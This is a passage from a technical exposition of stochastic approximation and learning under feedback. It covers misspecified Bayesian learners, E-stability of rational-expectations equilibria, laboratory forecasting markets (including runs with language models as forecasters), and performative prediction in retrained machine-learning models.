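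x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n × (½ − Y_n)

The next height is lowered if the glass breaks and raised if it doesn't, by amounts that shrink as n grows. Robbins and Monro proved that such a sequence of heights converges to the right level in probability, and in 1954 Julius Blum proved that it converges with probability one.

Beliefs often follow a recursion of the same type:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (signal − old estimate)

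If the step after t signals is 1/(t + 1), the estimate is simply the average of all the signals so far. For independent signals with a common mean, the law of large numbers then gives the limit. With feedback, the learner's estimate x_t determines its action, and the action affects the next signal. Let m(x) be the expected signal when the estimate is x, and let ξ_{t+1} be the difference between the actual signal and m(x_t). Then

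x_{t+1} = x_t + γ_{t+1} × [g(x_t) + ξ_{t+1}], where g(x) = m(x) − x

and γ_{t+1} is the step. The function g is the drift, and the noise ξ_{t+1} is a martingale difference.

The martingale law of large numbers used the same split into conditional mean and noise, but it did not restrict how the average of the conditional means changes over time. Here the conditional mean depends only on the current estimate, so the recursion determines how that average changes.

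The steps have to meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, because otherwise the estimate might stop before it reaches its destination. Steps of 1/t², for example, add up to only about 1.64. The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the total noise, γ_1ξ_1 + γ_2ξ_2 + …, has a finite variance and converges. Constant steps fail this second condition, so the estimate keeps fluctuating forever. Steps of 1/t meet both.

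### Why the path follows a differential equation

Without the noise, the recursion is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve the differential equation x′ = g(x) on a computer. Step t advances the equation's time by γ_t. After t steps of size 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/t, the elapsed time is about ln t + 0.58, so each further unit of time multiplies the period number by about 2.7.

To see what the noise does, start at period t and follow the path for T units of time, which takes it to about period t × e^T. Over this stretch, the drift moves the estimate by an amount that depends on T but not on t. The noise terms add up to something with a variance of at most

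v × [1/(t + 1)² + 1/(t + 2)² + …] < v/t

where v is the largest variance of a single noise term. If v = 1 and the stretch starts at period 10,000, the total noise has a standard deviation below 0.01. The stretch contains so many signals that their errors cancel, as in the ordinary law of large numbers. The signals do not share a single mean, but over a short part of the stretch the estimate hardly moves, so their means are nearly equal there.

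Small errors can grow, because a path that noise has pushed slightly off a solution has a slightly different drift. If the slope of g never exceeds L in size, an error grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) over a time T. For a fixed T this factor is constant, while the noise goes to zero as t grows. So over any fixed length of time, the late path stays arbitrarily close to the solution that starts from the same point.

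Lennart Ljung introduced this approach in 1977, and Harold Kushner and Dean Clark developed it in a book the following year. Most early work assumed that some function always decreases along solutions, which rules out cycles. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) set out the theory for general equations. The path follows one solution for a fixed time, then tiny errors shift it to a slightly different one, so its limit need not be the limit of any single solution. Under standard conditions, the set of points that the path approaches again and again is connected, and one can travel between any two of its points by following solutions for long times with arbitrarily small jumps in between.

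In one dimension, suppose g is positive and bounded away from zero between two values. The drift carries the estimate up through that interval, and the noise would have to add up to a fixed amount to bring it back down. The remaining noise is eventually too small for that. If the zeros of g are isolated and the path stays bounded, the estimate therefore converges to one of them.

The path can follow a cycle when there are two or more dimensions. Suppose the solutions of the equation circle a point once every 2π units of time. Each lap then takes about 535 times as many periods as the one before. A lap that starts at period 100 ends near period 53,500, and the next one ends near period 29 million. Someone who saw only the first 10,000 periods would probably mistake the movement for a trend.

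### A belief that feeds on itself

Consider a learner with mean belief x, whose own action makes the next signal it perceives equal to 2·tanh(x) plus noise with variance 1. The function tanh is S-shaped, with slope 1 at zero and limits of −1 and 1. The learner thinks that the signals come from outside and updates by averaging. The differential equation is

x′ = 2·tanh(x) − x

Its rest points, where the right-hand side is zero, are 0 and about ±1.915. At 0 the slope of the right-hand side is 2 − 1 = 1, so 0 is unstable. A small positive belief produces signals nearly twice as large as itself, and the belief rises. At 1.915 the slope is −0.83, so this point is stable. A belief above 1.915 produces signals smaller than itself, a belief slightly below produces larger ones, and both move back towards 1.915. By symmetry, −1.915 is also stable.

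The table shows the equation's solution starting from a belief of 0.1 at period 100. The last column gives the standard deviation of the sum of all future noise terms, each weighted by its step size.

| Period | Time since period 100 | Belief according to the equation | Noise still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 1.68 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 6.9 | 1.88 | 0.003 |
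| 1,000,000 | 9.2 | 1.91 | 0.001 |

Periods 100 to 10,000 span only 4.6 units of the equation's time. After 10,000 signals, the belief is still well short of its limit, although it was clear much earlier which limit it was approaching.

The equation predicts the belief poorly at the start, when the noise still to come is as large as the belief. Near zero, the recursion is approximately x_{t+1} = x_t × (t + 2)/(t + 1) + ξ_{t+1}/(t + 1). Dividing by t + 2 shows that the ratio x_t/(t + 1) changes only through noise, with each period's noise weighted by 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)). From a belief of 0.1 at period 100, the noise has about a 4% chance of reversing the sign of this ratio, in which case the belief goes to −1.915 instead. From the same belief at period 1,000, the chance is practically zero.

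### How fast beliefs converge

Near a stable rest point x*, the drift is approximately −k × (x − x*), where −k is the slope of g. Without noise, the error shrinks like e^(−kτ) in the equation's time τ, which is t^(−k) in periods. By period t, an error that entered through the noise of period i has likewise shrunk by a factor of (i/t)^k. Adding up the variances gives, for k above 1/2,

variance of the error ≈ v/[(2k − 1) × t]

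so the typical error shrinks like 1/√t, as it does for the average of independent draws. Independent draws are the case k = 1, where the formula gives v/t. If k is below 1/2, the effects of early noise fade so slowly that they dominate, and the error shrinks only like t^(−k). At exactly 1/2, the variance is about v × ln t/t. Chung (1954), in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method*, established the size of the errors in Robbins and Monro's procedure and conditions under which their distribution approaches a normal one.

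Since g(x) = m(x) − x, the condition k > 1/2 means the expected signal must rise by less than half a unit for each unit rise in the belief.

| Rise in the signal per unit rise in belief | Slope of g | Typical error when v = 1 | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0.58/√t | 4-fold |
| 0 (no feedback) | −1 | 1/√t | 4-fold |
| 0.17 (the tanh learner at 1.915) | −0.83 | 1.22/√t | 4-fold |
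| 0.75 | −0.25 | proportional to t^(−0.25) | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | proportional to t^(−0.1) | about 1,000-fold |

Self-correcting feedback makes the estimate more precise than an average of independent draws, while strong self-reinforcing feedback makes convergence extremely slow. With a slope of −0.1, a learner's error after a million periods is still about 40% of its error at period 100. Knowing that beliefs converge is therefore of little help in predicting beliefs after a realistic amount of data unless the slope is also known.

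An experimenter can avoid the slow case by using steps of c/t with a large enough c, which multiplies the effective slope by c. Around 1990, Boris Polyak and David Ruppert independently proposed taking longer steps and averaging the estimates, which also avoids the slow case. A Bayesian can do neither, because Bayes' rule fixes the steps at about 1/t.

### Misspecified learning with one summary statistic

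A Bayesian's belief is a distribution, and it does not always move in steps of order 1/t. When a learner is deciding whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.25 or 0.75, each flip multiplies or divides the odds by three, however many flips came before. The differential equation method needs a summary of the belief whose steps do shrink. Heidhues and colleagues (2021) identify a class of problems in which the learner's mean belief is such a summary.

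In period t the learner takes an action a_t and sees an output Q(a_t, b_t), where b_t is an outside condition, such as a teammate's productivity that day. This condition equals a fixed number Φ plus independent normal noise. The learner wants to learn Φ but wrongly thinks that output is Q̃(a_t, b_t). By assumption, Q̃ rises strictly with b and can account for every output, so the learner infers from each output exactly one value of the outside condition, b̃_t, which solves Q̃(a_t, b̃_t) = Q(a_t, b_t).

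The learner treats the inferred values as independent normal draws with mean Φ. With a normal prior, its posterior for Φ is normal too. The posterior variance depends only on the number of periods, so the posterior mean x_t is the only part of the belief that depends on the data, and it follows

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ_t × (b̃_{t+1} − x_t), with γ_t = 1/(t + 1 + σ²/v_0)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and v_0 the variance of the prior. The learner also believes that it can infer b_t equally well after any action. It therefore sees no reason to experiment, and even a patient learner maximises its expected output in the current period.

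Let a*(x) be the best action for a learner who is certain that Φ = x. The drift is

g(x) = E[b̃(b, a*(x))] − x

which Heidhues and colleagues call the learner's "mean surprise", as an outside observer who knows the truth would compute it. If g(x) is positive, the learner keeps inferring conditions that are better than it expects, and its belief rises. Their theorem is that, with probability one, the mean belief converges to a point where g crosses zero from above, so that g is positive just below the point and negative just above it.

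The theorem requires that the inferred value never differ from the true one by more than some fixed amount D. This keeps the learner's belief bounded. A second learner with the same prior who infers every b_t correctly has a mean belief that converges to Φ, and the two learners' mean beliefs never differ by more than D because both are weighted averages with the same weights. The inferred value must also not be too sensitive to the action. Finally, the learner's remaining uncertainty must affect its action by at most a multiple of 1/t^c, for some positive c. Since each step is about 1/t, replacing the actual action with a*(x) changes the belief by a total of at most a multiple of 1 + 1/2^(1+c) + 1/3^(1+c) + …. This sum is finite, so the total change from late periods onward is negligible.

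In this setting, the single-action Berk–Nash equilibria are exactly the actions a*(x) for which g(x) = 0, and the equilibrium action is always the learner's only optimal one. Even so, learning never converges to an equilibrium where g crosses zero from below. With finitely many actions, a uniformly strict equilibrium is stable because a small change in beliefs does not change the action, but with a continuum of actions, every small change in beliefs slightly changes the action and therefore the data.

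A pricing example shows why Heidhues and colleagues need continuous actions and beliefs. Average demand is 6 − 3a at price a, but the firm thinks it is Φ − a and learns about Φ. If the firm believes Φ is x, it charges x/2 and sees average demand of 6 − 3x/2. It then infers that Φ is 6 − x on average, and subtracting its current belief gives g(x) = 6 − 2x. The belief converges to 3 and the price to 1.5. At that price the firm earns, on average, the 2.25 per period it expects, although a price of 1 would bring in 3. The slope of g is −2, so convergence is fast.

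Suppose the firm considers only Φ = 2 and Φ = 4. If it believes Φ = 2, it charges 1, and the average demand of 3 is what it would expect if Φ were 4. If it believes Φ = 4, it charges 2, and the average demand of 0 is what it would expect if Φ were 2. Any single observation can also move an intermediate belief substantially, so beliefs and prices fluctuate forever. Prices also fluctuate forever if the firm has a normal prior but can charge only 1 or 2. Then g jumps from 1 to −1 at a belief of 3, where the firm is indifferent between the two prices, and the equation needs the extension in the section on differential inclusions.

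The method also works if the learner thinks the outside conditions follow an exponential distribution and has a matching prior, since its mean belief is again a weighted average with steps of about 1/t. The true conditions can have any distribution with a finite variance, because only the learner's model determines how the learner updates. Heidhues and colleagues also cover some learners who do not follow Bayes' rule, such as one whose current belief affects how it interprets each new signal. They conjecture that their method extends to several dimensions if the learner sees enough separate signals to infer each unknown, as when a firm learns the level and slope of demand from several shops.

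### Several possible limits

The tanh learner is a special case of an application in the same paper. People choose an action, such as how much to spend, to match economic conditions. The true state of the economy is 0 on average, but collective spending raises measured output by m(a), and nobody realises this. People therefore infer b + m(a) when the true shock is b. Their best action equals their mean belief, so g(x) = m(x) − x. The paper assumes m is symmetric around zero, bounded and increasing, with a slope above 1 at zero that falls as a grows. The function 2·tanh(x) meets these conditions.

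Beliefs therefore converge to a positive or a negative limit, each with probability 1/2 if the prior is centred on 0. Early luck decides whether people end up with what Heidhues and colleagues call "irrationally exuberant" beliefs or with unjustified pessimism. Contrary signals can make people switch between the two, but by the theorem only finitely many times. The belief 0 is also an equilibrium, and the only one at which people are right about the economy, but beliefs never converge to it.

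A farmer who learns about a new fertiliser can also reach different beliefs. Yield depends on the amount of fertiliser used and on its unknown average effectiveness. The true yield curve rises steeply and then flattens, but the farmer assumes the more gradual curve of an older technology. Heidhues and colleagues set up the example so that a farmer who knew the true effectiveness would use the right amount despite this mistake. At that amount, however, the yield is higher than the farmer's curve predicts, so the farmer overestimates the fertiliser's effectiveness, uses more of it, and ends up with a stable belief that is too high.

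Depending on the shapes of the curves, there may also be a stable belief that is too low. A farmer with early bad luck uses little fertiliser and gets a low yield. Because the farmer underestimates how much the yield depends on the amount, they mostly blame the fertiliser rather than the small amount. Under either belief, the farmer underestimates the profit from the fertiliser after its cost, and is therefore too likely to choose an alternative technology. The optimistic farmer underestimates the profit because they think that the high yield requires heavy use.

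### Why noise rules out unstable points

A solution of x′ = 2·tanh(x) − x that starts at exactly 0 stays there forever, but noise pushes the learner's belief away from 0. In the approximation near zero, x_t/(t + 1) converges to a random number, and the belief can stay near 0 only if that number is exactly zero. If the noise has a continuous distribution, that happens with probability zero.

Pemantle (1990), in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, proved a general version for a particle moving in any number of dimensions with steps of order 1/n. The particle cannot converge to an unstable rest point if the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional", meaning roughly that it can push the particle in every direction.

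In one dimension, from any late period t, the noise has at least a fixed positive probability of carrying the path a distance of order 1/√t from the unstable point. At that distance, the drift away from the point is strong enough that, again with at least a fixed positive probability, later noise never brings the path back. Given the history so far, the probability of converging to the unstable point is therefore always below some fixed number less than one. But along any path that does converge there, this conditional probability must tend to one, so convergence to the unstable point has probability zero.

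Heidhues and colleagues instead base their proof on the observation that the belief almost never equals an unstable point exactly, so it is always in a region from which the equation leads to a neighbouring stable point. They then apply a theorem from a textbook by Kushner and George Yin, which requires the path to return infinitely often to a closed and bounded part of that region. A path that converges to the unstable point eventually leaves every such part for good, so the theorem does not rule it out. Pemantle's argument fills this gap as long as the effect of the learner's remaining uncertainty on its action shrinks faster than the noise, whose size is of order 1/√t. This effect shrinks like 1/t under the paper's own sufficient conditions and is absent in the spending example.

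The theorem also assumes that g never touches zero without crossing it. At a point where it only touches, the drift pushes the belief towards the point on one side and away from it on the other. In *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991), Pemantle answered a question from Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth about whether such a point can be a limit in urn models, where the share of red balls determines the chance that the next ball added is red. Let k be the drift divided by the distance to the point, close to the point on the side where the drift points towards it. The distance shrinks like t^(−k), and the noise like t^(−1/2). If k is below 1/2, the noise eventually becomes too small to carry the path across, so the path can converge to the point. If k is above 1/2, the noise carries the path across, and the drift then takes it away. A smooth curve that touches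 zero has k = 0, so the assumption excludes points that can be limits.

### When the noise fades near the unstable point

Pemantle's theorem does not apply if the noise dies out near the unstable point, or if unstable points form a continuum. A continuum matters because the path could have probability zero of converging to each single point and still converge to one of them. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, ran into both problems. Their learner watches independent data and has finitely many models. After each observation, it moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior:

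new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update of the old belief

If γ shrinks like 1/t, this is a stochastic approximation in which the probability of each model is a coordinate.

Under this rule, the learner's predictions converge with probability one to the mixture of its models that is closest to the truth in KL divergence. With a fair coin and the two hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75, the Bayesian swings forever between near-certainty in one and in the other, while the cautious learner's belief converges to 1/2 on each and its predictions become correct. Convergence is slow because the slope at the rest point is only −1/4. The error shrinks like t^(−1/4), so it falls only ten-fold between period 100 and period 1,000,000. If γ stays constant instead, the belief need not converge, but Bervoets and colleagues show that for small γ it spends most of its time near the best mixture.

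Certainty in any single model is also a rest point, because a model with probability zero stays at zero. Suppose the learner is almost certain of 0.75 and gives the other hypothesis a tiny probability p. A single observation changes p by an amount proportional to p, so the noise vanishes as p goes to zero and cannot keep the learner away from certainty.

Bervoets and colleagues show that the drift does this instead. In the Bayesian update, a tail triples p and a head divides it by three, so p grows by a factor of 5/3 on average. A Bayesian's log odds still have no drift, but the cautious learner takes only a small part of each update, so the logarithm of its p rises by about (5/3 − 1) × γ per period on average. The steps γ add up to infinity, so if p stayed close to zero forever, the expected value of its logarithm would grow without limit, which is impossible because a probability never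 exceeds 1. The argument requires only a positive prior probability for each model, not noise.

The same idea works for a continuum of rest points. One of the paper's examples has three possible outcomes, with true probabilities 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The learner's four models assign these outcomes the following probabilities.

| Model | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
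| B | 2/8 | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| C | 2/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| D | 2/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Model D makes the same predictions as an even mixture of B and C. All beliefs that give no weight to A and equal weight to B and C therefore make the same predictions, and they form a line of rest points. Everywhere on this line, a Bayesian update multiplies a tiny probability of A by 6/8 × 2 + 2/8 × 2/3 = 5/3 on average, so the belief cannot converge to any part of the line. It converges to certainty in A, the model closest to the truth.

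## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Most of the learners discussed above changed their data through their own actions. In a market, one person's influence may be negligible, but everyone's forecasts together determine the prices from which they all learn. Farmers who expect a high wheat price plant more wheat, and the larger harvest lowers the price. Investors who expect a share price to rise buy the share, which pushes the price up.

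### Forecasting by the average of past prices

Economists often study this feedback with one linear equation:

p_t = μ + α × a_{t−1} + ε_t

Here p_t is the price in period t, a_{t−1} is the forecast everyone made beforehand, and ε_t is independent noise with mean zero. The constant α measures how strongly the forecast affects the price. In the wheat market, α is negative and equals −r/m if supply rises by r units for each unit rise in the expected price and demand falls by m units for each unit rise in the actual price. In stock markets, α is usually positive.

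A forecast a is right on average if a = μ + αa, which gives a* = μ/(1 − α). Economists call this a rational expectations equilibrium, a concept that John Muth introduced in 1961 with a market of this kind. The forecast a* is correct only if everybody uses it. Evans and McGough point out in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (2020) that if all other firms expected last period's price to recur, a well-informed firm would forecast μ + α × p_{t−1} instead.

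Suppose the forecasters know neither μ nor α and use the average of past prices. That would be a sensible estimate if prices were independent draws from one distribution. But the mean of each price is μ + α × a_{t−1}, which moves whenever the forecast does. Updating the average and substituting for the price gives

a_t = a_{t−1} + (1/t) × [μ + (α − 1) × a_{t−1} + ε_t]

This is a stochastic approximation with steps of 1/t, so by the method of the previous section, late forecasts follow the differential equation

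a′ = μ + (α − 1)a

The right-hand side is zero at a*, and its slope is α − 1. Forecasts therefore converge to a* if α is below 1 and move away from it if α is above 1. The condition α < 1 is an example of expectational stability, or E-stability.

The condition sets no lower limit on α. Suppose α = −2, there is no noise, and the first forecast is 1 too high. The first price is then 2 too low. People who expect the last price to recur then see a price 4 too high, then one 8 too low, and so on. People who forecast the average of past prices see prices that are 2 too low, 4 too high and 2 too low, so their average is exactly right after three periods.

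Positive feedback just below 1 also meets the condition, but convergence is then extremely slow. The gap between forecast and equilibrium shrinks like t^(α−1), which is t^(−0.05) if α = 0.95. About 70% of the original gap is left after 1,000 periods. Closing half of it takes about a million periods, and closing 90% takes about 10^20.

A wrong forecast almost fulfils itself. If everyone's forecast is 10 below the equilibrium, the average price is 9.5 below it, so the forecast is off by only 0.5. The running average of past prices then moves by 1/t of that difference.

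### From Bray's model to E-stability

In 1982 Margaret Bray showed that when people learn in this way, their forecasts converge to the rational expectations equilibrium with probability one if α is below 1, and that they cannot converge to any other value. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* simulates her model with μ = 5 and α = 0.7, starting from a forecast of 8, which is below the equilibrium of 16.67. At that forecast the price averages 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 10.6, so people underpredict, and they continue to do so by smaller and smaller amounts.

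An outside observer who knew how people formed their forecasts could therefore predict prices better than they do. If the model gave everyone the observer's forecast, prices would follow a different rule and that forecast would be wrong too. In 1987 Bray and David Kreps studied what happens if this correction is repeated indefinitely. In the limit, people already understand how everyone else learns, and they only have to learn about conditions within an equilibrium, not how to reach one.

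In Bray and Savin's *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification* (1986), forecasters observe a variable that shifts supply and regress past prices on it. They either use least squares or are Bayesians who may start with different beliefs but hold them with equal confidence. Their estimates again converge to the equilibrium coefficients only if α < 1.

Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, put such cases into one framework. Let β be the coefficients that people currently believe, and let T(β) be the coefficients that govern the data when people act on β. For the average-price forecasters, T(a) = μ + αa. Under regularity conditions, learning then follows

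β′ = T(β) − β

In a rational expectations equilibrium, a belief β leads to outcomes that match it, so T(β) = β. Marcet and Sargent proved that least-squares learners can converge only to such a point, and that they do so with probability zero if the linearised equation has an eigenvalue with a positive real part there. In their words, learners act on a "continually falsified assumption", because they treat the coefficients as constant while their own learning keeps changing them.

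Proving convergence with probability one also requires keeping the estimates in a region where the model makes sense. Marcet and Sargent sometimes ensure this with a "projection facility", a rule that makes people ignore any observation that would push their estimates out of a chosen range. The rule is artificial, and the theorem may have to assume it when beliefs affect the explanatory variables. In one of their examples, firms forecast an industry's capital stock from its past values and invest according to their forecasts. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* computes eigenvalues of −1.28 and −1.36 for one version of this example, so the equilibrium is stable. It also simulates the average-price model with α = 1.4, where the gap from equilibrium grows like t^0.4, or about sixteen-fold over 1,000 periods.

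George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja's 2001 book made E-stability a general tool for macroeconomics. Economists now use it to choose among a model's equilibria and to judge policies. In 2002, for example, James Bullard and Kaushik Mitra showed that a central bank's interest-rate rule can produce a unique equilibrium that the public cannot learn.

Applied work usually replaces the weight 1/t on the newest observation with a constant, typically between 0.01 and 0.05 for quarterly data. With α = 0.95 and a weight of 0.05, half the gap between the forecast and the equilibrium closes in about 280 periods instead of a million. But with a constant weight the forecasts keep fluctuating around the equilibrium, here with a standard deviation about 0.7 times that of the price noise.

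### Forecasting with a false model

In the cases above, people's regression has the right form once they reach equilibrium. Evans and McGough also consider forecasters who leave out a relevant variable. Suppose that

price = 0.5 × expected price + w_1 + w_2 + noise

where w_1 and w_2 are two cost shocks with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. People who use both variables learn to forecast 2w_1 + 2w_2, and the price equals this forecast plus noise.

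Now suppose they regress the price on w_1 alone and get the coefficient b. They forecast b × w_1, so the actual price is (1 + 0.5b) × w_1 + w_2 plus noise. Because w_1 and w_2 are correlated, a regression on w_1 also picks up half of the effect of w_2, and the next estimate tends towards 1.5 + 0.5b. The fixed point is b = 3, and it is stable because E-stability again requires only α < 1.

At this point the price is 2.5w_1 + w_2 plus noise. Omitting w_2 has changed the market as well as the forecast. The effect of w_2 has halved because no forecast uses it, and the effect of w_1 has grown because people attribute part of w_2's influence to w_1. The forecast errors are uncorrelated with w_1, so people can't detect the mistake from the regression they run.

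Economists call this outcome a restricted perceptions equilibrium. It corresponds to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because least squares picks the best-fitting models when errors are normally distributed.

### Laboratory markets with opposite feedback

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, tested how the sign of the feedback affects real forecasters. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describe the experiment in detail. In February 2003, 78 people, mostly students at the University of Amsterdam, formed 13 groups of six. Each person forecast the next price in 50 successive periods. In six groups the feedback was negative:

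price = 60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + noise

In the other seven it was positive:

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. A perfect forecast earned half a euro, and the reward fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. Participants were given a verbal description of the market but not its equation, and they could not see one another's forecasts. In earlier Amsterdam experiments, participants forecast two periods ahead in asset markets but only one in commodity markets, so the researchers could not tell whether the forecasting horizon or the sign of the feedback mattered. In this experiment, the markets differed only in the sign of the feedback.

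| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Periods before most people in every group forecast within 5% of the price | 7 | 3 |
| Price | Settled near 60, mostly before period 10 | Moved slowly around 60, or stayed above it |
| Earnings | Mostly close to the maximum | Mostly close to the maximum |

Groups with positive feedback agreed sooner, but on the wrong price. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) shows one group whose forecasts converged near 30 within two or three periods. If all six people forecast 30, the price averages 31.4, so each still earns about 96% of the maximum. With negative feedback, the same forecasts would produce a price of 88.6, and nobody would earn anything.

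The feedback coefficient was below 1 in both treatments, so E-stability predicts eventual convergence in both. If everyone first forecast 30 and then used the average of past prices, the third forecast would be 60.7 with negative feedback, but with positive feedback the forecast would still be only about 36 after 50 periods. That the positive-feedback markets did not settle at 60 within 50 periods is therefore no evidence against averaging.

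Their oscillations are better evidence, because averaging would have produced a slow climb from 30 towards 60, but prices in most of these markets crossed 60 several times. A rule that extrapolates trends explains this better. If everyone forecasts the next price by adding the latest price change to the latest price, positive feedback of 20/21 produces waves about 29 periods long, each half the size of the one before. Under negative feedback, the same rule makes deviations from 60 alternate in sign and more than double each period.

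Hommes therefore fits the data with a model in which people switch between four simple rules according to how well each has recently performed. In the simulations, a rule that moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest price comes to dominate under negative feedback, while trend-following rules dominate under positive feedback. The forecasters in this model learn which rule to use, but which rule works depends on the market they create.

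### Errors that do not cancel across people

The experiment also bears on the law of large numbers applied across people instead of over time. Muth argued in 1961 that individual forecasting mistakes hardly matter for the market as long as they are not strongly correlated, because they cancel when many people's forecasts are added up.

Heemeijer and colleagues split the squared forecast errors into a part due to differences between people and a part due to the error in the group's average forecast. The shared part averaged more than 60% of the total in both treatments. If six people made independent errors of equal size, it would be one sixth. The 60% figure overstates the shared mistakes because random noise in the price affects all six people equally. Even if all six forecast exactly 60, their errors would be entirely shared.

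In the positive-feedback markets, the average forecast and the price both remained away from 60 for long stretches, whereas they would have stayed near it if individual mistakes had cancelled out. The participants could not communicate, but they saw the same past prices and extrapolated them in similar ways, so their errors went in the same direction.

### Later experiments

Bao, Dai and Duffy (2024), in *Least Squares Learning?*, tested whether people learn by least squares. The price was 9 − 0.5 × expected price + 0.9 × weather, plus noise, so the equilibrium forecast was 6 + 0.6 × weather. Participants knew that price was a linear function of weather, and in each of 50 periods they chose the intercept and slope of their forecast. The experiment therefore recorded how people revised their models, whereas earlier experiments recorded only their forecasts.

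By a loose criterion, 97.8% of the participants' price forecasts converged to the equilibrium. A stricter criterion required forecasts to be within 5% of the equilibrium, and 55.2% met it when the weather varied widely, compared with between 10% and 18% in two treatments where it varied little. In the treatment with widely varying weather, 12 of the 29 people adjusted their coefficients roughly as least squares would, and nobody did in the other two.

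Many participants settled on a wrong pair of coefficients that forecast well enough. Weather averaged 10, so 9 + 0.3 × weather gives the same average forecast as the correct formula. That formula typically missed by about 0.5, half the size of the noise, when weather varied little, and by about 1.7 when it varied more. Similarly, the firm could not separate the intercept from the slope because its actions varied too little, but here the variation came from the weather.

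*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reran the Amsterdam markets with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of the human forecasters. When the models were given their reasoning from at least three earlier periods and gave varied answers, prices converged quickly under negative feedback and more slowly under positive feedback. The models' forecasting rules differed less from one another than people's did.

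In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put 15 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, into an asset market with six forecasters. The price was the average forecast of the next price plus 3, all divided by 1.05, which again gave an equilibrium of 60 and feedback of about 0.95. Some markets settled near 60, while others produced bubbles, defined as prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Forecasters who averaged past prices could not produce such a bubble from starting forecasts between 0 and 100, because each price would be closer to 60 than the average forecast that produced it.

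Results in markets that mixed different models varied widely between runs with identical settings. Some advanced models forecast values near 60 when grouped with similar models but followed trends when others did. Doing so could raise their profits and also make prices more volatile. E-stability can classify an equilibrium as stable for a given learning rule, but in these markets the rule depended on the other forecasters.

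### Retraining on data that a model has changed

The same feedback occurs in machine learning. A bank whose model predicts many defaults may charge higher interest, which causes more defaults, and the bank then trains its next model on the results. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt called this performative prediction. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces.

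Suppose the developer repeatedly uses a model, collects new data and retrains on those data alone. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the model's parameters, γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the training loss, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes with the data and the parameters. After each round, the model's distance from the stable model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before.

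For example, suppose the default rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the predicted rate. Predicting an average with squared error gives γ = β, so the condition is 0.4 < 1, which holds. If the model predicts 5%, the default rate is 8%. The retrained model then predicts 8%, the default rate rises to 9.2%, and further retraining converges to 10%. A stable model need not be the most accurate one available, because a different model might make people's behaviour easier to predict.

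Retraining on the latest data alone is like expecting the last price to recur, so it fails when outcomes respond strongly and negatively to predictions. Suppose drivers avoid roads with long predicted travel times, and each extra minute predicted shortens the actual time by 1.2 minutes. Each retraining then overshoots by more than the one before. Training on the data from all rounds would converge, because the response of −1.2 is below 1 and so E-stability holds. In 2024 Pedram Khorsandi and colleagues proved that using data from earlier rounds lets retraining converge for a wider class of problems.

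## Action frequencies and differential inclusions

The forecasters and developers in these examples could adjust by any amount, so a small change in belief had a small effect on the data. A learner with only a few actions may keep taking the same one while its belief changes, until the belief passes a point of indifference and the learner switches to another. At such a point the differential equation may no longer have a solution.

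For the firm that believes average demand is Φ − price and can charge only 1 or 2, the velocity of its belief jumps from 1 to −1 at a belief of 3. A solution reaches 3 in finite time and then cannot continue. It cannot leave 3 because the velocity on either side points back towards 3, and it cannot stay there because neither price gives a velocity of zero.

The firm switches between prices of 1 and 2 so often that its belief hardly moves. A differential inclusion describes this by allowing the belief to move at any velocity between −1 and 1 when it equals 3. This range includes zero, so a solution can stay at 3.

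### From choices to an inclusion

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto built a general method on this idea in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*. They follow the shares of the actions, because these shares determine which models fit best and may converge even when the action does not. The shares obey the recursion

σ_{t+1} = σ_t + (1/(t + 1)) × (1(x_{t+1}) − σ_t)

where 1(x) is a list with a 1 for action x and a 0 for every other action. If a firm charged 10 in three of its first ten periods and does so again in the eleventh, the share goes from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7/11 = 4/11.

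This recursion has the form of a stochastic approximation, but has no noise term if the learner never randomises, because the current belief then determines the next action. Chance enters only through the belief. The recursion is hard to use because the belief depends on the whole history, not just on σ_t.

To remove the belief, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto use their result that the posterior average of the excess divergence given σ_t tends to zero. So at a late date, the learner's belief puts almost all its weight on models that fit σ_t nearly as well as the best ones. Replacing this belief with one held only on the best-fitting models introduces a small error, which can change the optimal action when the learner is near indifference. They therefore track every action that is optimal under some belief on the best-fitting models. An action that is optimal under a sequence of beliefs is also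 optimal under their limit, so the vanishing errors can't bring in an action from outside this set.

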